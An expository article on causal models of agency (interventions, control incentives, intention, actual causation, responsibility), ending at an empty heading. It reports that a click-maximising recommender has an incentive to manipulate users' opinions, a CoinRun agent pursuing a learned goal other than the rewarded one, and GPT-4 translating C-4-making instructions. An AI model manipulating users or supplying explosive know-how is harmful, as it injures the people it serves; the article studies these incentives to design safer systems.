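# Causal models of agency and what they can prove about an agent's power over outcomes

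## Structural causal models and the questions asked of agents

Causal models of agency are mathematical models for stating exactly how an agent is related to an outcome, for example that a driver caused a crash, could have prevented it, or had no influence on it. In this literature, an agent is anything that selects its own actions, including people, firms and software. Most of the work uses structural causal models, the formalism of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, traces these models to the linear equation systems that econometricians and social scientists have used for almost a century. Pearl generalized those systems by allowing the equations to be nonlinear.

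A structural causal model predicts the effect of a change by altering one mechanism and holding all the others fixed. This is a persistent difficulty in modeling agents, because an agent is a mechanism that may itself change when something around it changes.

### Variables, equations and contexts

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives the standard definition of a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable X has an equation, a function F_X that computes X's value from the values of the other variables. For instance, if F_X(u, y, z) = u + y, then X is 5 whenever U = 2 and Y = 3, regardless of the value of Z.

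Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, supply an example small enough to solve by hand. A human driver and an automatic driving assistant jointly control a car, and an obstacle detector sends signals to the assistant. Two exogenous variables settle whether there is an obstacle on the route (U_O) and whether the driver is paying attention (U_Att). Every variable is either 0 or 1, and there are six equations:

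- O = U_O (there is an obstacle)
- Att = U_Att (the driver is attentive)
- HD = not-O or (O and not-Att) (the human driver keeps driving)
- ODS = O (the detector reports an obstacle)
- DA = HD and not-ODS (the driving assistant keeps driving)
- Col = DA and HD and O (there is a collision)

For both HD and DA, 1 means "keeps driving" and 0 means "brakes". The driver brakes only when there is an obstacle and the driver is attentive. The assistant keeps driving only when the driver does and the detector is silent. A collision occurs only if there is an obstacle and neither the driver nor the assistant brakes.

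In each equation, the variables on the right determine the variable on the left, and not the reverse. For example, an obstacle causes the detector's report, but the report does not cause the obstacle. Many authors, including Sjölander, therefore write ":=" instead of "=". A causal graph shows these directions as arrows. It has an arrow from X to Y if changing X changes Y for some setting of the remaining variables. In the car example, the arrows include those from O to HD, ODS and Col, from ODS to DA, and from HD to DA and Col. If the arrows never form a loop, the graph is acyclic, and every value can be computed by starting with the variables that have no incoming arrows and following the arrows from there.

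This computation requires only a context, meaning a setting of the exogenous variables. If U_O = 1 and U_Att = 0, there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted, so O = 1 and Att = 0. The driver does not brake, so HD = 1. The detector reports the obstacle, so ODS = 1, and the assistant brakes, so DA = 0. With DA = 0, the last equation gives Col = 0, meaning the car stops in time.

The other three contexts also end without a collision. Because ODS always equals O, the assistant keeps driving only when there is no obstacle, and a collision requires one. The car therefore never crashes under its own equations, so any question about how it might crash involves changing an equation.

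### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention is a change of that kind. In the simplest case, it replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. The usual notation is do(X = x), or [X ← x] in the logical literature. Switching off the detector is do(ODS = 0), which replaces the equation ODS = O with ODS = 0. In the context with an obstacle and a distracted driver, HD is still 1, but the assistant now gets no signal, so DA = 1 and Col = 1. The table shows this and two other interventions in the same context.

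| | O | Att | HD | ODS | DA | Col |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| do(ODS = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(DA = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(HD = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting a variable differs from observing it. Someone who observes a silent detector in the unaltered car can conclude that the road is clear, since ODS is 0 only when O is 0, but someone who has just disconnected the detector can conclude nothing about the road from its silence. An intervention changes only what lies downstream of it in the graph, a property that Halpern and Pass call "no backtracking". They add that people sometimes reason upstream when they imagine alternatives ("if the detector had been silent, the road must have been clear"), and that ordinary causal models do not allow this.

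An intervention can set a variable to a constant, but a soft intervention replaces the variable's function with a different one. For example, it could make a detector report an obstacle exactly when there is none.

A counterfactual applies an intervention to a case that has already happened. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, list three steps for evaluating one: working out the context from the evidence (abduction), making the intervention (action), and solving the altered equations in the same context (prediction). Suppose an investigator knows only that, on some drive, the detector reported an obstacle and the driver did not brake. ODS = 1 implies O = 1, and a driver who keeps going towards an obstacle must be distracted, so the context is U_O = 1, U_Att = 0. Setting ODS to 0 in that context gives a collision, so the investigator can say that the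 car would have crashed had the detector been off.

With less evidence, the answer becomes a probability. An attentive driver would have braked anyway, so if the investigator knows only that the detector reported an obstacle, the probability that the car would have crashed is the probability that the driver was distracted.

A claim about a single case can be false even when the corresponding claim about averages is true, and most claims about what an agent did are about a single case. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, gives a two-variable model of a drug that helps most patients but harms a hidden minority of one in ten. In the model, 90 percent of patients are in good health if everyone gets the drug, and 10 percent if no one does. A patient in the minority, however, does badly with the drug and would have done well without it. A doctor who knows only the averages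 is right to prescribe the drug but still harms this patient. Beretta also points out that nobody can check a counterfactual claim directly, because the alternative never happened. The claim's accuracy depends on the equations used to derive it.

### Modularity

The step from "the equation for ODS is now ODS = 0" to "the car would crash" relies on an assumption about the other five equations, namely that they stay as they were. This is modularity. For models with probabilities it has a compact form. The joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable,

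P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ),

where a variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. An intervention on one variable replaces that variable's factor and leaves the rest of the product alone. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) illustrates the point with a garden hose: turning it on wets the ground, but it does not alter the way in which rain wets the ground. Without modularity, the same paper notes, there is no do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from data.

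The idea is older than Pearl's models. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) traces it, under the name "autonomy", to the economists Ragnar Frisch in 1938 and Trygve Haavelmo in 1944.

Modularity is an assumption about the world. A structural causal model always lets us replace one equation and keep the others, but Beretta separates this rule of the formalism from the claim that the real system behaves accordingly. That claim can fail in two ways. First, the intervention may affect more than the model supposes. An experiment meant to knock out one gene may disturb several others, and *Causal Structure Learning* proposes modeling it as an intervention on all the genes it directly affects. Second, the system may react to the intervention. In Beretta's example, doctors eliminate a virus by vaccination and the virus then develops resistance to the vaccine, so a mechanism that nobody intervened on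 changes. Adding more targets to the modeled intervention does little to help here, because the second change is a consequence of the first. Agents can cause the same kind of failure, since they too can adapt to an intervention.

### Five questions about an agent

"The detector brought about the safe outcome" sounds like one claim. It could be an answer to any of at least five questions.

1. Can the agent affect the outcome at all? This asks whether any change in what the agent does, in any context, would make a difference.
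2. Did it cause the outcome? This concerns one particular course of events, and the best-known answer is the Halpern-Pearl definition, in the version of *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).
3. Could it have prevented the outcome, given what the others did? Here the agent may act differently while everyone else goes on following their equations.
4. Can it ensure the outcome whatever the others do? Now the others may do anything, and the agent, alone or in a coalition, needs a strategy that works against all of it.
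5. Would it choose to? That depends on what the agent is trying to achieve, which none of the six equations records.

These questions can have different answers in the car example. With an obstacle and a distracted driver, the detector's signal is a but-for cause of the safe outcome, because without it the car would have crashed. Yet the detector cannot ensure safety, since the car still crashes if the assistant ignores the signal and the driver does not brake. The driver contributed nothing to the safe outcome by driving on, but could have ensured it by braking, because a collision requires HD = 1 whatever the detector and the assistant do.

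These differences matter when people assign responsibility. Kerkhove and colleagues observe that in work based on causal models, a group is responsible for an outcome if it caused the outcome, while in work based on strategies, a group is responsible if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome. Some definitions combine the questions. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), agents act one after another, and an agent is responsible for a failure if, given the choices made before its turn (as in the third question), it could have guaranteed success whatever later agents did (as in the fourth).

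### Decision rules, and why agents strain modularity

The fifth question requires two more terms. A decision rule maps what an agent observes at one decision to a choice, possibly at random, and a policy is all of an agent's decision rules together. In the car example, the driver's equation for HD is a decision rule that takes two binary inputs, O and Att, and returns "keep driving" or "brake". The inputs can combine in four ways, so the driver has 2⁴ = 16 possible deterministic rules. The detector has one input and only four possible deterministic rules: report obstacles correctly, report them the wrong way round, always report an obstacle, or never report one.

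A structural causal model specifies one rule for each agent, but not why the agent follows that rule rather than another. Causal games, the framework of Hammond and colleagues, leave the decision variables without equations and add utility variables for what each agent wants. Once every agent has picked a policy, the policies supply the missing equations and the result is an ordinary causal model. To work out what an agent would choose, one looks for the policies that best serve its utility. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) defines incentives in this way. For example, a training procedure incentivises unfairness if every optimal predictor is unfair.

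But if an agent picks its rule for a reason, a change in its surroundings can give it a reason to pick another. Suppose someone switches off the detector and tells the driver. A cautious driver who tends to daydream and knows it might refuse to drive on, which replaces the equation for HD with HD = 0. Then do(ODS = 0) leads to no collision, and the calculation in the table is wrong for this driver. If nobody tells the driver, the old equation stands and the calculation is right. The physical change to the car is the same in both cases, but modularity holds only in the second.

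Adding an arrow from ODS to HD, so that the driver's choice can depend on the detector, is not enough to repair the model. A dead detector gives ODS = 0 whether or not the road is clear, so a driver who reacts only to the value of ODS cannot tell a dead detector from a working one on a clear road. The warned driver is responding to the change in the rule that links O to ODS.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe the conflict in general terms. Much of causal machine learning assumes that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. A standard example is the physical law relating altitude to air temperature, which is the same in every country, however mountainous. An agent's decision rule violates this assumption because it depends on the mechanisms that determine what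 the agent's actions will achieve. Kenton and colleagues therefore represent each mechanism with its own "mechanism variable", so that the graph can show when one mechanism depends on another.

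## Reading an agent's possible influence off a causal graph

A causal graph can sometimes show whether an agent's choice could affect an outcome at all, which is the most basic question about the agent's power. Let D be a decision and X some other variable. If the graph has no directed path (a chain of arrows, each followed from tail to head) from D to X, then no intervention do(D = d) changes X in any context, in any structural causal model with that graph.

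Computing X requires the values of its parents, then of their parents, and so on back to the exogenous variables. If no directed path runs from D to X, D is not used in this calculation, so replacing D's equation cannot change X. In the car example, no path runs from the detector's report (ODS) to the driver's choice (HD), so the driver does the same thing whatever the detector reports. Rewriting all six equations would not change this, provided the new ones added no arrows.

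The result limits only the effects of the agent's act. Someone who predicts the agent's policy may react to the policy itself, even when no path in the graph leads from the act to that reaction.

### Why a path proves less

A path from D to X shows only that influence is possible. The driver's choice has two directed paths to the collision variable Col, one direct and one through the driving assistant (DA). But while the detector works, the driver's choice doesn't change Col, because the assistant brakes for every obstacle. The arrows are all correct, but both paths carry influence only when the detector fails to report an obstacle.

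Suppose a mechanic miswires the detector so that it signals an obstacle only when there is none (ODS = not-O). The graph doesn't change. But when there is an obstacle ahead, the detector now gives no signal, the assistant copies the driver, and the driver's choice decides whether the car crashes. The driver can therefore affect the outcome in this car but not in the original one, even though both cars have the same graph.

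Causal graphs support negative claims about influence better than positive ones. If there is no path from an agent's decision to an outcome, the agent can't influence that outcome in any model with that graph. If there is a path, whether the agent has influence depends on the model's equations. An extra arrow in the graph can only stop an analyst from ruling out an influence that doesn't exist, but a missing arrow can lead the analyst to "prove" that an agent is powerless when it isn't.

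### Causal influence diagrams and control incentives

An agent may be able to affect something without having any reason to. The graph has to include what the agent wants in order to represent its reasons. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are acyclic causal graphs with decision nodes, utility nodes, and "structure" nodes for everything else. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before choosing, and no arrows leave a utility node. A full model adds equations and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. As in causal games, the agent's policy supplies the equation for the decision. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected sum of the utilities.

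The main example is a recommender system that observes a model of a user's original opinions and chooses which posts to show them. The posts influence the user's later opinions, and together the two determine how often the user clicks, which is the system's utility.

The earlier concept of an "intervention incentive", from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), depended only on whether the agent would gain from being able to set a variable directly. By that test, the recommender could have an incentive to control the user's original opinions, even though they existed before it chose anything. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised the concept for including events that the agent cannot feasibly bring about.

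The instrumental control incentive defined by Everitt and colleagues reflects the agent's limits and covers only the effect of its decision on utility through a variable X. U is total utility, and X_d is the value X would have had under decision d. U_{X_d} is the utility when X takes the value X_d and everything else follows the agent's actual decision. Given what the agent observes, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes the expected value of U_{X_d} differ from that of U.

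In a toy version of the recommender, let D = 1 be a provocative post and D = 0 a calm one. The user's later state I is 1 (agitated) after a provocative post and 0 after a calm one, and the number of clicks is 1 + 2I − D. A provocative post is less attractive in itself, but agitated users click more. The provocative post yields 2 clicks and the calm one yields 1, so the optimal choice is D = 1. If the post stays provocative but I takes the value it would have had after the calm post, the number of clicks falls from 2 to 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Because changing I alone changes the number of clicks, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's state.

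The graph alone is often enough to tell whether an incentive is possible, without any calculation. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

The theorem has two parts, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that without such a path there is never an incentive. If the decision cannot reach X, then X_d equals X. If X cannot reach utility, changing X does not change U. In both cases U_{X_d} = U. Completeness means that whenever the path exists, some choice of equations and probabilities for that graph produces the incentive. So no criterion that uses only the graph can do better. But completeness does not show that a particular model with such a path has the incentive,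 just as a path from HD to Col did not show that the driver could cause a crash.

Everitt and colleagues also use the criterion to redesign the recommender. Instead of rewarding it for actual clicks, the designers reward it for predicted clicks, calculated from the posts and a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The new diagram has variables of three different kinds:

| Variable | Path from the posts? | Path to utility? | What follows |
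|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | No | Yes | The recommender cannot affect them |
| Later opinions | Yes | No | It may affect them, but has no control incentive |
| Predicted clicks | Yes | Yes (they are the utility) | It may have a control incentive |

The redesign removes a reason for the recommender to manipulate users, but does not prevent it from changing them. If provocative posts have the highest predicted clicks, the system will still show them and users will become agitated. Everitt and colleagues state that their concept does not cover such side effects, even when every optimal policy produces them.

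### What an agent intends

*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) points out that an investigator could identify all the effects of an action and still not know which of them was the reason for it and which were side effects.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To test definitions of intention on this case, suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that lightning will burn the garage down anyway, in which case the insurer pays 150 whatever Bob does. Without lightning, it pays 100 if Bob lights the fire and nothing if he doesn't. The trouble of lighting the fire lowers his utility by 10, the car burns whenever the garage does, and Bob doesn't care about the car. His expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1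 × 150 − 10 = 95 if he lights the fire, and 0.1 × 150 = 15 if he doesn't.

The definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts with the agent's probabilities over causal models and contexts, along with a utility for each complete outcome, and then proceeds in three steps.

1. *Intending the action.* The agent performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to do better. Bob intended to light the fire, since 95 is more than 15.
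2. *Intending to affect a variable.* Hold the variable at the value it would have if the agent performed the action. If some alternative then becomes at least as good as the action, the agent intended to affect that variable. With the payout held at what the fire would bring, doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 105, which beats 95. Bob therefore intended to affect the payout. With the car held as burned, doing nothing is still worth only 15, so he did not intend to affect the car.
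3. *Intending a particular value.* The agent intended to affect the variable, thought the value possible given the action, and expected no other possible value to be better.

The second step needs two further clauses. The first is for agents with more than one sufficient reason to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so holding one death fixed never changes his decision. The definition therefore allows the variable to be held fixed together with others. The second clause requires this set of variables to be minimal, meaning that holding only some of them fixed would not be enough to change the decision. Otherwise Bob would count as intending to affect the car, because holding the payout and the car fixed together removes his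 reason for lighting the fire.

The third step is meant for cases like a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. In Bob's case, though, this step gives the wrong answer. After a fire the payout may be 100 or 150, and 150 is better. Under this step, Bob therefore intends the payout of 150, which he gets only if lightning strikes and his own fire makes no difference, and does not intend the payout of 100 that he lit the fire to get.

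Ward and colleagues raise both objections, using a recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Their own definition holds outcomes fixed in some contexts and not in others. An agent following a policy π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a context e if one can choose a set of variables that includes O, and a set of contexts for each of them (with e among the contexts for O), such that

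E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the chosen variables held at their π-values in the chosen contexts]

for some alternative policy π′. The choice must again be minimal, now in its contexts as well as its variables.

If the payout is held at 100 in the contexts without lightning, doing nothing is worth 105 to Bob, which is more than the 95 he expects from the fire. He gets 150 in the lightning contexts whatever he does, so fixing the payout there too would change nothing, and minimality excludes those contexts. Bob therefore intentionally causes the payout of 100 when there is no lightning, but he never intentionally causes the payout of 150. This is surely the right result, and it illustrates a theorem Ward and colleagues prove, that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

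Intention also provably has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of O only if a directed path runs from its decision through O to its utility. In Bob's diagram no arrow leads from the car to his utility, so the graph alone shows that he did not intend to destroy it.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive over an outcome without intending it, even though the two concepts share a criterion. Suppose Bob is fond of Alice and loses 5 if her car burns. There is now a path from the fire through the car to his utility, and he has an instrumental control incentive: his expected utility is 90, but it would be 94.5 if the car fared as it would have without his fire. He still doesn't intend to burn the car, which he regards as a loss. The definition of the incentive requires only that the two expectations differ,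 so it covers effects the agent regrets as well as those it seeks, which makes "incentive to control" a slightly misleading name.

Some lawyers would object that Ward and colleagues' definition is too lenient on Bob because it captures only direct intent, where the agent wants the result. The law also recognises indirect or "oblique" intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A person who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but that is a weak defence against a murder charge. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) therefore requires an adequate account to allow for indirectly intended side effects, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach for this purpose. The narrower definition is still the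 right one for explaining why Bob acted, but it is insufficient for deciding what to charge him with.

Both definitions also depend on the "reference set" of alternatives to which the action is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. They suggest including default and socially expected actions in the set, but accept that people may disagree about which set is right.

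### What the graphical results assume

All of these results depend on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, an agent who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death, because the hit is what stops the trolley. If a single variable stands for both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for an agent who cannot even imagine the man surviving the hit. That rule is reasonable, but it requires whoever draws the graph to decide first what the agent can imagine.

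The graph must also be correct and, most importantly, have no missing arrows. The redesigned recommender is safe only if its click predictions are based on the user's original opinions. If engineers retrain the prediction model on users whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, an arrow runs from influenced opinions to predicted clicks, restoring the path that the redesign removed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal structure must be known, but add that designers often know much of it because they chose it. Their criteria also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

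What an agent can affect depends on how the world works, but what it intends depends on how it believes the world works, so the correct graph for intention is the agent's own model. Both papers discuss the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's story of a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the driver's own model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intentionally kill his uncle by running him over. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) assumes for simplicity that the agent knows the true graph. For cases where the agent doesn't, it cites Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (2025) on taking into account what the agent knows and believes.

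Finally, the results about incentives and intentions assume an agent that optimises. The no-path result holds even for a confused or random agent, which still cannot affect anything its decision has no causal path to. But an incentive is a fact about optimal policies, and a real system may be pursuing something else. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on the video game CoinRun, where the goal is to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on towards the end of the level. An influence diagram with the coin as the utility would have represented what the designers rewarded rather than what the program had learned to do.

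Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, which requires no knowledge of the agent's utility. An agent intended an outcome if fixing that outcome makes the agent change its policy. By this test, the CoinRun program did not intend to get the coin, but another program, trained with coins in many different places, did. The behavioural and utility-based definitions provably agree for an agent that responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains from the change. Compagno and Zennaro drop the optimality assumption so that their account can cover agents with biases or limited computing power.

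The behavioural test can be hard to interpret for agents that are only roughly optimal. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have alerted the model to the text's subject, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than specify what the user knew, so the refusal doesn't reliably show that GPT-4 had intended to teach them.

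## Actual causation: what an agent did bring about

The outcomes an agent brings about can differ from the ones it intended. Courts usually determine causation with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. In a structural causal model, this means intervening on the act's variable and seeing whether the outcome changes.

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the outcome anyway. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a case of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. Neither is a but-for cause, so by this test the fire has no cause.

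In cases of preemption, one potential cause produces the outcome before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw isn't a but-for cause. Yet Suzy plainly broke the bottle and Billy did not. Preemption is harder to handle than the forest fire, because a definition of causation has to count Suzy's throw as a cause and not Billy's, even though either throw would have been enough.

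### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern then simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, and the verdicts below follow this 2015 version except where they mention an earlier one. Let X be one or more variables, x their values, and φ the outcome. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

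- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There is a set of variables W and an alternative setting x′ such that φ would have been false if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w*] makes φ false, where w* is the actual setting of W.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 rules out acts and outcomes that never occurred. AC2 is the but-for test with some variables held at their actual values. The set of these variables, W, is called the witness, and when W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would have caused it too.

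The rock example needs variables for who throws (ST and BT), whose rock hits the intact bottle (SH and BH), and whether the bottle shatters (BS). The equations are SH = ST, BH = (BT and not-SH), and BS = (SH or BH). In the actual context both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

If only ST is set to 0, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. In fact Billy's rock did not hit, so the actual value of BH is 0. If BH is held at 0 while ST is set to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause, with {BH} as its witness. Billy's throw has no such witness, because when BT is set to 0, Suzy's rock still hits no matter which other variables are held at their actual values.

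The 2001 and 2005 definitions also allowed an analyst to set W to values it never had, subject to further restrictions, and so counted too many things as causes. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills a prisoner with a different gun. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because the analyst may set W so that B shoots and C doesn't. The 2005 revision fixed this case but not all the others. If a candidate wins an election 17–2, the two voters on the losing side are not causes of the victory, but under both earlier definitions they become causes if a third candidate is added for whom nobody votes. The 2015 definition avoids both results because it only allows W to be held at its actual values.

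A drawback of the newer definition is that when either the lightning or the match would have been enough to start the forest fire, neither counts as a cause, because the forest still burns if one is removed while the other is held fixed. The cause is the pair, and each member is only part of a cause. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. An advantage is that the definition distinguishes this case from one where the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, which makes each a cause by itself. The earlier definitions made each a cause in both cases.

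### Who kept the car from crashing?

In the driving example, when there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted, the car stops only because the detector signals (ODS = 1) and the assistant brakes (DA = 0). Kerkhove and colleagues point out that both are therefore but-for causes of the safe outcome (Col = 0). The driver's failure to brake (HD = 1) is not a cause, because there would also have been no crash if the driver had braked.

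If the driver is attentive, the driver brakes (HD = 0). The assistant also brakes (DA = 0), since it keeps driving only when the driver keeps driving and the detector is silent. The safe outcome is now overdetermined. Setting HD to 1 leaves ODS at 1, so the assistant still brakes and Col stays at 0. Setting DA to 1 leaves HD at 0, so Col also stays at 0. Freezing other variables at their actual values doesn't produce a collision in either case, so neither HD = 0 nor DA = 0 is a cause alone. Setting both HD and DA to 1 produces a collision, so HD = 0 and DA = 0 together are an actual cause of the safe outcome.

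The safe outcome here has four actual causes. Each must combine something that made the driver brake with something that made the assistant brake. For the driver, this is either HD = 0 or the driver's attentiveness, Att = 1. For the assistant, it is either DA = 0 or the detector's signal, ODS = 1. Checking the equations confirms that all four pairs qualify and that there are no other causes.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

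Being a cause is all or nothing, which hides some differences that people care about. Hana Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. Under the 2001 definition, which they use, every vote for the winner is a cause in both elections, but a single vote seems to matter less in the landslide. They define the degree of responsibility of an event for an outcome as

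1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of variables whose values one must change before the outcome depends on the event in the but-for sense. If the event is not a cause, its degree is 0. At 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so the degree is 1/6.

For the safe outcome of the car, the formula gives these degrees:

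| Context | Driver's action | Detector's report | Assistant's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, distracted driver | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Obstacle, attentive driver | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, one change is enough to make any agent's contribution decisive. For example, if the assistant had kept driving, the outcome would have depended on whether the driver braked. The bottom row contains zeros because there was no obstacle to hit, so nothing the agents did made a difference.

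Chockler and Halpern suggest using the same numbers to measure fault tolerance. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure, while a degree of 1/3 means the system could survive two simultaneous failures. By this measure, the car can survive one failure if its driver is attentive and none if the driver is distracted.

The formula needs adjusting for the 2015 definition, which never changes the values of variables outside the cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version by Halpern, which is 1 divided by the total number of variables in the cause and its witness. The agents in the car keep the same degrees, but Suzy's falls from 1 to 1/2. Freezing Billy's miss changes nothing, so the older formula doesn't count it, but the newer one does. Chockler and Halpern had also arrived at 1/2 for an analyst who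 refuses to consider a perfectly aimed throw that misses.

Responsibility depends on the facts, but blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the models and contexts that the agent considered possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

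The same calculation works for good outcomes, where "credit" would be a better word. Suppose the assistant knows there is an obstacle and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the driver is distracted. Its degree of credit for braking is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6.

Courts sometimes care about what an agent should have known. Relative to their own beliefs, a doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has a degree of blame of 0 for a death those side effects cause. A lawyer can argue that the side effects were well documented, so blame should be calculated with the probabilities of a doctor who had read about them. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about whose probabilities to use, but it does not settle which choice is right.

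There is some evidence that the responsibility formula resembles how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the responsibility participants assigned to individual players more accurately than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the true number.

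Both numbers leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives it had, which matter to whether an act was wrong. Neither number therefore measures moral responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern don't claim that either does.

### Verdicts depend on the choice of variables

Billy's throw is not counted as a cause of the bottle shattering only because the model has variables for whose rock hit it. With variables only for Suzy's throw (ST), Billy's throw (BT) and the bottle shattering (BS), the rock example has the same structure as the forest fire, and the two throws are jointly the cause. A critic can fairly ask whether the conclusion that Suzy broke the bottle comes from the definition or from the modeler's choice of variables.

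The problem also affects the car. We can add a variable R = (HD and not-DA) for a rescue, which happens when the assistant brakes while the driver keeps driving, and rewrite the collision equation as Col = (O and HD and not-R). The car still crashes in exactly the same circumstances. When the driver is attentive, R = 0 because the driver has already braked. If we set HD to 1 and hold R at 0, the car crashes, so the driver's braking is now an actual cause by itself. AC3 then eliminates all four pairs, so the assistant's braking is no longer part of any cause. If we instead add a variable for a driver who brakes when the assistant does not, the assistant's braking is a cause by itself and the driver's is not.

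Degrees of responsibility are just as sensitive. In the 11–0 election, if a model represents five of the voters as a bloc with a single variable, each remaining voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2, because changing that variable changes five votes at once.

Halpern accepts that verdicts are relative to a model and considers this an advantage. There may be no uniquely right model, and disagreements about a cause are often disagreements about how to describe the situation, so a formal definition helps people focus their argument on that description. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* adds that including a variable for a mechanism shows that the modeler cares which mechanism operated. On this view, someone who includes R wants to know whether the assistant had to override the driver.

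That is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it concedes a lot, because a statement such as "The driver caused the car to stop safely" is incomplete until someone names the variables. In a dispute between a driver and the maker of a driving assistant, each side would have a reason to propose its own variables. Halpern's definition lets us see exactly where their models differ, but it provides no rule for choosing between them.

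### What counts as normal

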